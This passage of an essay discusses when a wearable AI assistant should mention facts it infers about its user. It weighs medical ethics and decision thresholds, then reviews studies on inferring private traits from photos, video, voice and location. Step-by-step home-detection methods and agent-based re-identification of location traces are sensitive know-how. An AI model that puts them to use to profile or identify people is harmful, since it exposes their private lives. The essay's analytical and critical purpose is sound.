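Davies and Savulescu add the condition that people must have some idea of what they are refusing. A patient who hears only that "something has come up" in a test and declines to hear more has not made even a minimally informed choice. The same would be true of a user who switches off "personal insights" without knowing whether the phrase covers film recommendations or warnings about suspicious moles.

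Berkman's objections are more practical. In a survey of nearly 5,000 members of the public, 98% said they would want to know about a genetic risk of a life-threatening but preventable condition. People also tend to overestimate how badly and how long bad news will affect them. If doctors asked everyone in advance, some patients would refuse life-saving information by mistake, because many do not read or understand consent forms. Berkman would therefore tell patients that doctors report serious findings by default. Patients who objected unprompted would get counseling, and doctors would respect their refusal if they still objected afterward.

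This is a good argument for warning people about preventable cancers, but it offers little support for comments on a user's pregnancy, religion or mood. Berkman limits it to serious conditions with strong evidence and an effective medical response, which excludes even Huntington's disease. He also acknowledges that the survey answers were about hypothetical cases.

Scholars also disagree about how much weight to give a person's wish not to know. Dive (2021), in *From a Right to a Preference*, treats this wish as one consideration among several. Davies (2020), in *The right not to know and the obligation to know*, argues that patients may have a duty to learn something and still have a right that their doctors not tell them. The choice between these positions determines whether an assistant must treat a user's "don't tell me" as final or can override it when the danger is serious enough.

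### Where the comparison with medicine fails

Unlike a patient, someone who asks for dinner ideas has not gone to a doctor for help. Dermatologists' reactions suggest how much this difference matters. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, 91% of program directors were comfortable telling a hospital patient about a suspicious growth unrelated to the consultation, but they reported that level of comfort in only 7% of their answers about strangers outside healthcare.

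Users of an assistant have usually not given anything like medical consent either. Yom-Tov and Cherlow found that only 0.05% of a sample of about 116 million search engine users opened the terms of use during a month. They also observe that search engine users, unlike people who donate data to medical research, do not expect researchers to examine their data for medical purposes.

No clinician is involved either. The explanatory report to the Oviedo Convention says that predictive genetic tests must come with appropriate counseling. A doctor can examine the patient, order a second test and stay with them while they absorb the news, but glasses can do little more than recommend seeing a doctor. Part of Berkman's argument is also weaker here, because it gives some weight to the distress of doctors who have to keep quiet about a danger they could help prevent, and an automated inference need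 not put any professional in that position.

Davies and Savulescu argue that the right not to know applies only against particular people in an institution, such as a patient's doctors. A father who tells his daughter that he has Huntington's disease therefore does not violate it, although he reveals that she is at risk too. It is unclear whether an assistant is more like the father or a doctor. It may spend all day with the user, as a relative might, but the company behind it has an institution's power without a doctor's professional duties, which may call for a firmer right to refuse information. Davies and Savulescu reject an absolute veto partly because it could prevent doctors from doing basic parts of their job, but that objection hardly applies to an assistant answering everyday questions, such as what to have for dinner.

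Continuous sensing also creates far more chances for error than a medical appointment. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that an assistant checks 500 observations a day for signs of trouble and wrongly raises an alarm for one in 1,000. The user would get a false alarm every two days on average. On the other hand, an assistant can ask about preferences repeatedly. Berkman worries that a choice someone makes when young and single may not suit them once they have children, and thinks it unrealistic for medicine to keep asking. A device worn every day could ask again each year.

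### Horvitz's rule

Decision theory can be used to combine these considerations. Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read the email a user had opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability, the program did nothing, asked a question or opened the calendar.

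Horvitz compares the expected utility of acting (A) with that of not acting (¬A). G means that the user has the goal in question, ¬G that the user does not, and p is the probability of G given the evidence:

Acting: p × u(A,G) + (1 − p) × u(A,¬G)

Not acting: p × u(¬A,G) + (1 − p) × u(¬A,¬G)

The program should act when the first total is larger. To apply this to an inferred fact, let A mean stating the fact and G mean that the fact is true. Call the benefit of a true statement B, which is u(A,G) − u(¬A,G), and the cost of a false one C, which is u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G). Speaking is then better than silence when pB > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

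p > C/(B + C)

Suppose the assistant suspects that the wearer has left the gas on. Say a correct warning does 100 units of good (B) and a false one does 5 units of harm (C), since the wearer only has to look at the stove. The threshold is 5/105, or about 5%, so the assistant should speak if the probability is higher than that, even if it is probably wrong. For congratulations on a pregnancy, say B is 2, because the wearer probably knows already, and C is 50. The threshold is then 50/52, or about 96%. The invented estimate based on the vitamins earlier gave a 42% chance that the wearer was pregnant, which is far too low to justify speaking.

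The values depend on the situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted interruption does more harm when the user is concentrating, which raises the threshold, and that failing to help does more harm when the user is in a hurry, which lowers it. Mentioning a pregnancy would be more harmful with a guest at the table. If the wearer asked about a medicine that can cause birth defects, raising the subject would be much more helpful, and 42% could be more than enough.

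### When a true statement is unwelcome

LookOut estimated what the user wanted, so a correct guess led to a welcome action. But an inferred fact can be true and still unwelcome, in which case B is negative. With B = −10 and C = 50, speaking results in a loss of 10 even when the assistant is certain (p = 1). The formula gives a threshold of 50/40, or 125%, which no probability can reach.

An assistant will rarely know in advance whether a remark is welcome. Suppose that a true remark about a pregnancy does 10 units of good for a user who welcomes it and 40 units of harm to one who does not. The remark then does more good than harm on average only if more than 80% of pregnant users would welcome it. Better cameras would help the assistant estimate whether a user is pregnant, but would do little to reveal what she wants to discuss.

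Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, estimate welcome separately. Their agent calculates the probability that the user needs help and the probability that the user would accept an offer, and it intervenes only if:

p(accept) ≥ C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + p(need) × C(missed help))

Suppose that offering unwanted help is as bad as missing a real need. If the user certainly needs help, the system should offer it only when the user is at least 50% likely to accept. If the chance of need is just 20%, that threshold rises to 83%. On 233 test clips of people coding, writing and going about daily life, 23% of the system's interventions were false alarms, compared with more than half for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two older general-purpose models. The test covered offers of help, so the results provide little evidence about whether people want to hear intimate facts.

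The rule also needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 70% of the cases the system rates at 70% should turn out to be true. When Fu and colleagues tested thresholds alone, using poorly calibrated estimates of need, a fixed 50% cutoff did better than the formula. The fixed cutoff caught 92% of the occasions for help, compared with 72% for the formula, and had slightly fewer false alarms.

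Acceptance is an imperfect measure of benefit, since people accept flattery and dismiss warnings about their drinking. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) cautions against automatically maximizing trust, engagement or acceptance. Its framework subtracts separate penalties for interruption, questions, mistaken actions and lost privacy from the benefit, and it limits the probability of a severe loss. A defender of the right not to know would want a user's refusal to be another fixed limit, because a large enough estimated benefit could outweigh a penalty.

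### Options between speech and silence

Horvitz includes asking a question as a third choice, alongside making a statement and staying silent, which produces two thresholds. Suppose a correct statement gains 20 points and a false one loses 30, a question gains 16 if the fact is true and loses 4 if it is false, and silence scores 0. The assistant should then stay silent if the probability that the fact is true is below 20%, ask if it is between 20% and about 87% (as at 42%), and state the fact if it is higher.

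Whether the question does little harm depends on its wording. Davies and Savulescu imagine asking Mill's traveler whether he wants to know if the bridge is safe. Nobody would ask that about a bridge they knew to be sound, so "the asking does the telling". "Are you pregnant?" has the same problem. Davies and Savulescu contrast the bridge question with prenatal screening for Down's syndrome, which clinics offer in every pregnancy, so the offer reveals nothing about a particular patient. "Is there anything you'd rather not eat?" also reveals nothing if the assistant asks everyone who wants dinner ideas. If it asks only after seeing prenatal vitamins, an observant user could work out why.

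General advice can also help without disclosing an inference. An assistant could add a line to every raw-fish recipe saying that doctors often advise against raw fish during pregnancy, though this would slightly clutter the answers for everyone else. Yom-Tov and Cherlow prefer something more targeted, such as an advertisement that offers diagnostic help to people whose searches suggest an illness. They regard a click on a properly worded advertisement as informed consent. But the system makes its inference before anyone clicks, and a user who learns why the advertisement appeared will no longer see it as general.

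Horvitz also recommends doing less when the evidence is weak. If LookOut could not identify the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week. An assistant that sees an odd mole could likewise suggest a routine skin check without naming a cancer.

Most personal subjects, such as a pregnancy, are not urgent, so an assistant can wait for a private moment to raise them. *FLUID* (2026) describes an assistant that guides people through physical tasks and can delay what it says. It prepares a possible remark, then speaks, holds or discards it as the evidence changes. If the user asks it to wait, it holds its remarks until the user has finished and drops any that no longer apply. Waiting has a privacy drawback, because the assistant has to store the inference in the meantime. People also disagree about the right moment to speak, so *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026), a benchmark built on unscripted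 human conversations, accepts several possible points for a contribution.

The remaining option is to agree in advance which subjects the assistant may raise. LookOut let users set their own thresholds for when it asked a question or acted, and many people already choose which health alerts their smartwatches send. Anthropic and OpenAI have rules on proactive sharing, but a general rule cannot reflect what a particular user wants on a particular subject. Yom-Tov and Cherlow consider a consent form that leaves health alerts off unless the user turns them on, and a separate service for people who want continuous screening. They expect only a minority, probably wealthier than average, to sign up for the service. They also warn that people who rely on it might put off seeing a doctor because no alert has come.

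Berkman's doubts about consent forms apply to these settings too, so a sensible compromise would be to turn on warnings of serious, preventable danger by default and let users opt in to the rest. The categories would have to be fairly broad. Davies and Savulescu point out that a patient who agrees to hear every diagnosis except one will learn something from the doctor's silence. Similarly, a wearer who has blocked only pregnancy could infer that she is pregnant if her glasses comment on everything else about her health but stop suggesting sushi without explanation.

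## Experiments on what photos, first-person video and sound reveal

Horvitz's rule requires a probability that the inferred fact is true, and the 42% in the vitamins example was invented. Since 2024, researchers have measured how often AI models correctly guess people's characteristics from photos, video and sound. The models' scores are easy to misread because they depend on who supplied the correct answers, how many options the model chose from, and whether someone picked the material because it contained clues. A score of 75% would be impressive for a choice among twenty occupations, unless 75% of the people in the test were teachers, because a model could then get that score by always guessing "teacher".

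### Photos of rooms and belongings

Before vision-language models, software usually needed a picture of a person to recognize their personal traits. In *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models*, Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues (2024) tested whether these models could infer such traits from people's surroundings instead. They used photos from Reddit, where members post under pseudonyms. In one example, a model used a Green Bay Packers logo on a dormitory wall to suggest that the resident came from Wisconsin.

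The researchers labeled the photos themselves. They wrote down whatever they could infer about the person who posted each one, searching the internet where necessary, and dropped any label that conflicted with that person's last 100 comments. This produced 554 labels for eight attributes: sex, age, occupation, income, education, relationship status, home location and the place in the photo.

OpenAI's GPT-4V did best of the seven models, matching 77.6% of the labels. It matched 94.5% of the labels for sex, 77.4% for occupation and 74.4% for age, but only 46.3% for income. It still matched 76.4% when no part of the person was visible. The paper doesn't report how many labels random guessing would match overall, and some of the results are based on very few labels. For relationship status, the model only had to decide whether someone had a partner, and it matched 18 of 26 labels, while coin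 flips would match 13 on average.

A label existed only if a researcher had already found the answer in the photo. The 77.6% therefore measures how well GPT-4V matched a careful human investigator, and is only weak evidence of how often an ordinary photo reveals personal details about its owner. *Who Can See Through You?* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the dataset has about 280 photos, or about two labels per photo out of a possible eight. Even this may be high for everyday pictures, because Tömekçe and colleagues searched parts of Reddit that were likely to have suitable ones.

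GPT-4V and the researchers differed more in speed than in skill. Labeling took the researchers about 40 hours, while GPT-4V processed the whole set in five minutes for $12. Most people's photos used to be fairly safe from this kind of scrutiny because nobody would spend the time.

### Ten photos of one person

An assistant that someone wears every day sees many images of their life, not just one. *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset called PAPI to test what a collection of photos reveals. For the dataset, 251 volunteers from 31 occupations each supplied ten photos and answered questions about twelve attributes, including age, income, daily routine, health, personality type and tendency to lead.

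Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 79.7 points out of 100 when given all of a person's photos at once. A system that examined the photos one at a time and in small groups, then combined the results, averaged 90.5. Fifty people with higher education tried the same task on 50 of the volunteers and averaged 75.5. They took about eleven and a half minutes per volunteer, while the system took about three and a half.

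In a test on 50 volunteers, Claude's score rose from 62.2 with five photos to 72.5 with seven and 79.7 with ten. An eleventh added less than half a point. *MultiPriv* (2025), a benchmark that covers 36 attributes and more than 50 models, traces most of the privacy risk to models' ability to reason and link details across images, rather than to perception alone. An assistant's stored record therefore matters more for privacy than any single picture. A bottle of vitamins is weak evidence of a pregnancy, but a bottle, a clinic letter and a new crib seen over three months are much stronger evidence.

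PAPI probably overstates what a random set of photos would reveal, because Liu and colleagues asked volunteers to choose pictures that subtly reflected their attributes, then checked that the photos were consistent with the volunteers' answers. Some volunteers sent similar public images instead of their own to protect their privacy.

The scores also include partial credit for near misses, so they are not percentages of correct guesses. The paper gives no score for random guessing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best-scoring model, judged how close each guess came to the truth for age, region, occupation and personality type, so it graded some of its own guesses.

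### EgoPrivacy and the person behind the camera

Someone's photo collection often includes pictures of them, while smart glasses point away from their wearer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EgoPrivacy*, asked how much first-person footage still reveals about the person wearing the camera. Their benchmark, which they presented at the machine learning conference ICML, has seven tasks in three groups:

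- **Demographic:** guess the wearer's gender, race or age group.
- **Individual:** find another clip of the same wearer, either from a wearable camera or from a camera that filmed them from outside.
- **Situational:** find a clip from the same place, or outside footage of the same moment.

The clips come from two existing collections that show each activity both from the wearer's viewpoint and from outside. Ego-Exo4D supplied 5,625 clips of people doing skilled activities in 131 settings. (The paper gives the number of participants as 740 in one place and 839 in another.) Charades-Ego supplied 4,000 clips of daily life that 112 people recorded in their homes. Li and colleagues used Charades-Ego only for testing, to see whether results held for different footage.

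Some Ego-Exo4D participants had reported their demographic details, but many had not, so the researchers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label the rest. Five workers watched three or four third-person clips of each person and chose from two genders, three races (Asian, Black and White) and three age groups (young, middle-aged and senior). The researchers discarded labels with less than 80% confidence and left out other racial groups because the collections included too few people from them.

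They then tested several models, some unmodified and some after extra training on labeled clips. The table shows the best results for Ego-Exo4D from first-person footage. "Guessing" means always naming the most common group in the demographic tasks and picking a clip at random in the matching tasks. A match counts only if the model's first choice is right.

| Task | Guessing | Best without extra training | Best with extra training |
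|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 60.7% | 73.2% | 71.8% |
| Race | 54.2% | 65.4% | 72.0% |
| Age group | 79.5% | 79.6% | 80.7% |
| Same wearer, first-person clip | 0.6% | 4.9% | 81.3% |
| Same wearer, outside clip | 0.6% | 7.3% | 50.3% |
| Same place | Not given | 28.6% | 89.2% |
| Same moment, outside clip | 0.1% | 2.0% | 15.4% |

From first-person footage alone, gender was the only attribute that models recovered with 70–80% accuracy without extra training, though the paper's abstract says they can do the same for identity, scene and race. Identity and scene needed extra training. Without it, the best model found another first-person clip of the same wearer less than 5% of the time.

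#### How much better than guessing?

On Ego-Exo4D, the best untrained model was barely more accurate at identifying the wearer's age group than a program that always guessed the most common one. That program would score 79.5%, and the model beat it by less than a fifth of a percentage point. On Charades-Ego, which has a different mix of ages, the same model's accuracy fell to 32.9%, about what it would get by choosing among the three groups at random.

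The results for gender and race are more convincing. The best untrained models beat always guessing the most common group by 12 points for gender and 11 for race, and accuracy on Charades-Ego was about the same or slightly higher. Li and colleagues examined which parts of the picture influenced a model's answers and found that the wearer's hands were especially influential. But a separate program that looked only at hands got gender right 45% of the time, worse than chance.

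Adding clips from other cameras that might show the wearer helped, and the best untrained model with access to them identified gender 79.5% of the time. Combining all of a wearer's first-person clips improved accuracy for gender but reduced it for age in every model on Ego-Exo4D, so the steady gains from extra photos in PAPI do not always carry over to video from glasses.

#### What the labels mean

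Because many labels came from workers watching outside footage, a "correct" answer often means only that the model's output matched strangers' impressions of how someone looks. That may be accurate enough for an advertiser, but it's a poor basis for deciding how to address a person. The categories are also few and broad. Distinguishing "young" from "senior" is not the same as determining someone's age, and the benchmark never tests a wearer who would describe their race as anything but Asian, Black or White.

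The 81% for matching first-person clips is the most striking result, since random choice would succeed less than 1% of the time. The test wearers did not appear in the training clips, so the models had not memorized them. But clips of the same person often share a room or an activity, which may have made matching easier. An assistant could use this ability to notice when someone else has borrowed the glasses and avoid adding a flatmate's medicines to the owner's profile.

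EgoPrivacy shows that a camera can reveal something about a wearer it never films. None of its seven tasks concerns health, pregnancy or religion, so it doesn't measure how well glasses could detect the facts people most want to keep private.

### Everyday clips and the option to say "unknown"

Models in these tests usually have to give an answer, whereas an assistant can decide it has too little evidence. *The Pervasive Blind Spot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) allowed models to answer "unknown". It used 508 videos that 58 people in China had already posted online. About 23% of the videos were filmed from a first-person viewpoint. The models guessed seven attributes of each video's creator, and 60 people each did the same for ten of the videos.

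For every attribute, the best model was more accurate than the people, and the paper calls this ability superhuman. But its accuracy figures leave out the videos for which a model answered "unknown". On marital status, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B was right 88.3% of the time when it gave an answer, but it gave none for 89.6% of the videos, so it answered correctly for only about 9% of all videos. The people always guessed and were right 47.6% of the time. They would have done slightly better by answering "single" every time, since 51.6% of the creators were single.

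Occupation had 22 options, so random guessing would be right about 4.5% of the time. Another Alibaba model, Qwen-VL-Max, answered for about three-quarters of the videos and was right for 35.1% of those, or about 27% of all videos. The people were right 29.9% of the time. Both clearly found real clues, but the model didn't get more answers right overall than the people did.

The cautious model is the better one for an assistant to follow, because a wearer loses little when the assistant doesn't guess their marital status. But caution did not guarantee accuracy. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no answer on marital status for 81% of the videos, and only 10% of its answers on the rest were correct.

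Average accuracy was about 12% for videos that rarely showed a person and about 39% for those that showed one most of the time. Tests on ordinary phone videos may therefore exaggerate what glasses reveal about their wearer, who is nearly always off camera. Shuffling the video frames lowered one model's accuracy on marital status from 72% to 61%, which suggests that the model had been using how people behaved over time as well as the objects around them.

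### Voices and background sounds

Pendants rely on sound, which carries information in the words, the voice and the background. *The Man Behind the Sound* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) first tested simple questions on public recordings. Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio identified a speaker's gender 98.1% of the time, compared with 49.9% for random guessing. It scored 68.0% for age (chance was 17.3%) and 39.6% for accent (chance was 4.9%).

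It scored 48.8% on illness, compared with 10.9% for chance. An older model from the same company scored 4.3%, below chance. The recordings came from collections of patients with six conditions, some of which directly affect movement or speech. Detecting a disease that changes how someone speaks is quite different from detecting one that doesn't affect the voice.

No public dataset had labels for all twelve attributes the team wanted to study, so they made two. For the first, they created 80 artificial people by combining real voices with other recordings that experts chose to represent attributes such as a health condition, occupation or habit. The second used 40 characters from six recent American television dramas. A system that combined an audio model with a language model averaged 86.7 points on the artificial people, with 97.8 for health and 74.7 for personality.

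These scores show that the system could recognize sounds that experts consider typical. Real people with the same condition may never make such a sound near a microphone, and actors often make a character's traits more obvious than in real life. In one respect, the artificial people could also be harder to assess than real ones, because combining traits at random removes real connections, such as the one between age and illness.

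As with PAPI, partial credit inflates the scores. When Wang and colleagues covered the recordings with noise designed to hide speech, the system still averaged 46.2. Either some clues survived, or the scoring gives poor guesses too much credit. The system beat 50 human listeners by 22.5 points, but that comparison used only three of the artificial people, too few to establish the size of the gap.

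#### Mood

Products such as the Friend pendant are marketed as recognizing their owner's mood. *The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 174 recordings of eight actors reading emotionally neutral sentences in a happy or angry voice. The model had to choose between the two emotions, so chance was 50%. Of the clips it answered, it was right for 84.6% of the happy ones but only 48.3% of the angry ones.

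In other words, it labeled about half of the angry voices happy. If a device with those rates recorded equal numbers of happy and angry voices, only about 62% of the voices it labeled happy would actually be happy. Qwen2-Audio did much better in the tests by Wang and colleagues, scoring 90.5% on recordings with eight emotions. But performers in such recordings are trying to sound happy or angry, and a tired owner at home may not sound like either.

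#### Voice and silent use

A voice can affect a model's answer even when nobody asks the model to identify the speaker. In an experiment by He and colleagues, GPT-4o received the sentence "I consider myself a great construction worker" in 43 synthetic voices, along with the question of whether the speaker should get a promotion. It recommended one for 65% of the male voices and 34.8% of the female voices. When the job was makeup salesperson, the figures were 45% and 26%, so stereotypes about which jobs suit men or women don't fully explain the gap. Some other versions of the test showed less bias or none.

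This is a simple case of silent use, since a manager would see only the recommendation. He and colleagues suggest giving a language model access to the sound itself only when the task requires it. An older design converts speech to text and gives the model only the words. This is enough for meeting notes and keeps tone, accent and background noise from the model, but it does not help when the words themselves are revealing, as in "the scan is on Thursday".

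### Clear evidence and weak guesses

The experiments cover three kinds of inference. In the first, the picture contains the fact or something very close to it, such as a name on an envelope. The second concerns traits such as gender and approximate age, which often affect how someone looks or sounds, though not always reliably. The third concerns personality, which has no fixed appearance, so models have to rely on loose associations.

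Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Privacy*, asked GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash which of 22 kinds of private information someone could infer from each of 6,736 images. They compared the models' answers with people's for 65 of the images. Agreement was above 90% for fairly objective categories, such as medical and financial information, but only 55–68% for ethnicity, emotional state and lifestyle. The models also tended to flag private information where people did not, except for ethnicity, which they flagged about 25% less often than people did.

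That test measures whether an image seems to support an inference, not whether the inference is true. Most of the accuracy scores come from models released between 2023 and 2025. Outside researchers cannot easily rerun the photo tests on newer models, because Fan and colleagues list both PAPI and the Reddit dataset as unavailable to the public. Tömekçe and colleagues found that generally more capable models made better inferences, so today's models probably read small labels and connect clues more accurately, though they still cannot find information that the picture doesn't contain.

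Personality type is the clearest example. PAPI uses the Myers-Briggs system, which describes people with four letters, each chosen from two options. Claude scored 59.2 on personality type when given the photos together, its lowest result among the twelve attributes. A random guess would match two of the four letters on average, so it would score 50 if the judge gave a quarter of a point for each matching letter. Claude would then be only slightly ahead of chance. The combined system scored 70.2, also its lowest result.

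The link to personality is even weaker in the audio study. Wang and colleagues had no recordings with personality labels for their first test, so they used emotion as a substitute. Detecting anger in one sentence reveals very little about whether the speaker is an angry person.

Income is also difficult to infer. In the study of everyday videos, Qwen-VL-Max picked the correct one of six income bands 18.4% of the time, barely above the 16.7% expected by chance. A photo can show an expensive kitchen without showing who paid for it. Liu and colleagues also found that Claude and GPT-4o too often placed people in higher social and economic groups.

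A model's explanation may not help a user spot a weak guess. In one video, a model concluded that the creator was female partly because of slow camera movements over stone railings and water, and single because no companion appeared. Zhang and colleagues tested such explanations by hiding the objects that models had cited and running the inference again. Phones reduced accuracy even when a model had cited them as important evidence. In the study by Wang and colleagues, an audio model correctly identified a speaker as Scottish, then changed its answer to American when asked to explain its reasoning.

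There is less evidence about gaze, and none of these experiments tested whether a model can infer illness or mood from eye movements. *EgoVeil* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) mentions an earlier system, PrivacEye, that combined eye movements with the view from a wearable camera to decide when to close the shutter. Using gaze to help recognize a private situation is a more modest goal than diagnosing the wearer.

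A model may read a picture correctly but misjudge whether the wearer considers its contents private. Wang and Zhang asked ten people to record their daily lives with Ray-Ban Meta glasses, collecting about six hours of video, and to mark what they wanted hidden. Most participants agreed that the security code on a credit card should be hidden, but three wanted to hide shipping labels that showed names and addresses, while two were happy to share unopened packages.

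The researchers then built a system to predict these choices. In one comparison, it scored 56.6% without a record of the wearer's earlier decisions and 95.8% with the full record. The measure gives equal weight to things people wanted to hide and things they did not, so guessing would score 50%. An assistant can apparently learn a wearer's preferences quite well, but mostly from the wearer's own earlier decisions. It therefore has to store what the wearer finds sensitive, which is itself sensitive information.

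### Rare conditions and repeated guesses

When a condition is rare, even an accurate model can be wrong about most of the people it flags. In a made-up example, suppose 1% of wearers have an illness, and a model detects it in 90% of those who have it (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those who do not (its specificity).

Among 10,000 wearers, 100 have the illness and the model flags 90 of them. It also flags 10% of the other 9,900, which is 990 people. Only 90 of the 1,080 people it flags are ill, or about 8%. The general formula is:

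P(ill given a flag) = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

With these numbers, that is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099), or about 0.083.

The model in this example is 90% accurate overall. A program that told everyone they were healthy would be 99% accurate but useless, because it would miss every case of the illness. The age scores in EgoPrivacy have the same problem. Judging whether an assistant should mention an illness requires knowing its sensitivity and specificity separately, as well as how common the illness is among its users. None of the experiments above provides all three for ordinary wearers.

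An 8% chance would still pass the 5% threshold for the gas warning, though not the 96% for congratulations on a pregnancy.

More evidence can raise the probability quickly. Before any flag, the odds that a wearer is ill are 1 to 99. Each independent flag from this model multiplies the odds by 9, because a flag is nine times as likely for someone who is ill as for someone who is not (0.9 / 0.1). A second flag raises the probability of illness to 45%, and a third raises it to 88%. An assistant therefore has reason to wait for more evidence before speaking.

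However, the flags have to be independent, and an assistant that watches the same home every day will often see the same clue again. If it flags the same medicine bottle in ten pictures and the bottle belongs to the wearer's partner, all ten flags are wrong for the same reason. A system that treats them as independent will become almost certain of a false conclusion.

False alarms add up over a year even if they are much rarer than the one every two days imagined earlier. Suppose an assistant has a 1% chance of raising one each day, and the days are independent. The chance of a year without any is then 0.99^365, or about 2.6%, so the wearer has about a 97% chance of at least one false alarm and would get between three and four on average.

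In practice, the errors would probably be spread less evenly. Someone who lives alone might never get a false alarm, while someone whose partner takes heart medicine could get one every morning.

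## Experiments on what location reveals

A location trace records only a device's coordinates and the time of each reading. Phones create one when apps log the phone's position, and an assistant that works through the phone may be able to read it. Most people's days are regular enough that a few weeks of readings show where they sleep and work. A photo can also reveal a location the phone didn't record, because a vision-language model may recognize the place.

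### From coordinates to a home and a workplace

Software that infers where people live from their location records usually assumes that they spend their nights at home. De Sojo, Lucchini and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Establishing validated standards for Home and Work location Detection*. They used location records from 4,599 people who had reported their own home and workplace, and from another 500 for whom experts had identified a home and workplace from the records. Those who reported their own addresses were most often at home between midnight and 6 a.m., and most often at work between 9 a.m. and 4 p.m. on weekdays.

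Their method, HoWDe, starts with a list of the places where the phone stopped. It then:

1. keeps one place for each hour, the one where the phone spent the most time, and drops days with too little data
2. calculates what share of the night hours, and of the weekday working hours, the phone spent at each place
3. averages those shares over several weeks and discards places that fall below a minimum
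4. picks the place with the largest share of night hours as the home, and the place that appears on the most working days as the workplace

The shares include only hours with data. If a phone reports its position for five of the six night hours and spends four of those five at one address, that address scores 80%.

With lenient settings, HoWDe found the right home for 93% of the self-reporting group and gave no answer for 4%. Strict settings raised accuracy to 97% but left out nearly two in five people. Accuracy was lower for workplaces, at 84% to 88%. Two earlier methods scored 82% and 79% for homes and 60% and 40% for workplaces. HoWDe did better partly because it skips people with patchy data. HoWDe did worse on the records from 2020, when the pandemic had disrupted people's routines, finding between 72% and 88% of homes.

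When software identifies the right home, it can locate it very precisely. Recalde, Sameen and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Validation of a Grid-based Home Detection via Stay-Time (GHOST) Software*, divide the map into squares and find the one where the phone spent the most time at night. With the best settings, their average error was 22 meters, which is often precise enough to suggest a building but not an apartment. However, they had self-reported home coordinates from only ten volunteers. They also warn that the usual assumption, that home is where the phone spends the most time at night, fails for night-shift workers, people with two homes and people whose phones report rarely. For example, the software could identify a hospital as the home of a nurse who works nights.

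Researchers often use where people live to guess other facts about them. *Behavioral calibration of mobile-phone GPS data for population-representative analyses* (2026) uses American census figures to assign each phone user an age group and an income group at random, in proportion to the mix in their neighborhood. If 30% of the adults there are 67 or older, each user has a 30% chance of getting that label. This is a reasonable way to make a large sample resemble the population, but each person's label is based only on their neighborhood, so an assistant should not store it as a fact about its user.

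*Toward Governance-Aware Autonomous GIS* (2026), a review of AI systems that handle geographic data, notes that people may agree to share GPS logs for fitness tracking but not for identifying where they live and work.

### What repeated visits suggest

Once software has a list of stops, it can match them to places on a map. Wang, Carroll and colleagues (2026), in *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?*, matched about 91% of the stops in their data from Shenzhen, China, to a listed place within 50 meters. The nearest listing isn't always the place someone visited. One building may contain a dentist, a fertility clinic and an accountant, and map coordinates don't show which floor a person went to.

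Repeated visits to a place make it more certain that a person has a routine there and make some explanations more likely, but they don't necessarily show the reason for the routine. A single visit to a church could be for a wedding or a concert. A visit every Sunday morning suggests worship, though the visitor may be a paid organist. Visits to a clinic every three weeks suggest a course of treatment, but the visitor may repair its equipment. Regular nights at a second address suggest a partner, but the address may belong to a parent who needs care at night.

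Some systems infer health from the kinds of places people visit. In *From Coordinates to Context* (2025), a language model labels each place by type, and the labels help another model recognize stress. The system was 6% more accurate than the best earlier method that used only GPS. It sends the language model general place types instead of coordinates to hide the person's address from the company that runs that model, but it still draws a conclusion about the person's health.

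### How few points single someone out

A person's location history can be unique even with their name removed. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues studied fifteen months of phone records from 1.5 million people. The records gave one location per hour, only as precise as the network's antennas allowed. Four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95% of the people.

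Coarser data protected privacy surprisingly little. The researchers found that uniqueness falls roughly as the one-tenth power of the data's resolution. If that rule held exactly, making the data ten times coarser would multiply the share of unique traces by 10^−0.1, or about 0.79, so most traces would still be unique.

The percentage of people whom four points can single out depends on the data. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* put it at nearly 75% in Shenzhen, where many phone users made few calls and so left fewer points. A follow-up from de Montjoye's group, *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, tested whether people are harder to single out in a larger population. Four points still singled out up to 93% of people, according to Thees, Müller and Templ (2026) in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*.

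Naming the owner of a trace that has been singled out takes outside information and used to require a skilled investigator. Thees and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do it, using simulated traces built around the real homes and workplaces of 43 consenting participants in Switzerland. Using only public sources, the agents correctly named 18 of the 43 and named the wrong person once. On average, each attempt took 17 minutes and cost $2.24. In a 2007 experiment that Thees and colleagues cite, a researcher named only about 5% of 172 drivers from their GPS traces.

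The two success rates are not directly comparable. The Swiss participants were a convenience sample, and 33 of them appeared by name on a company website. About half lived in single-household buildings, where an address reveals much more than it would in an apartment block. Still, the result suggests that deleting the name from a detailed location trace is not enough to make it anonymous.

The company behind an assistant usually knows its customer's name already, so the main danger to users is that it will pass on "anonymous" traces that someone else can connect to them. Thees and colleagues mention one data broker's file with more than 50 billion location records from 12 million American phones.

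### Guessing demographics and routines

*HiCoTraj* (Xie, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) turned a week of each person's location records into text that listed the places visited, the times and the type of activity. It then asked two small language models, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B, to guess the person's age group, income and education. The table gives the better of the two models' results for each trait.

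| Characteristic | Options | Random guessing | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 4 | 25.0% | 44.2% |
| Income | 6 | 16.7% | 29.3% |
| Education | 5 | 20.0% | 25.4% |

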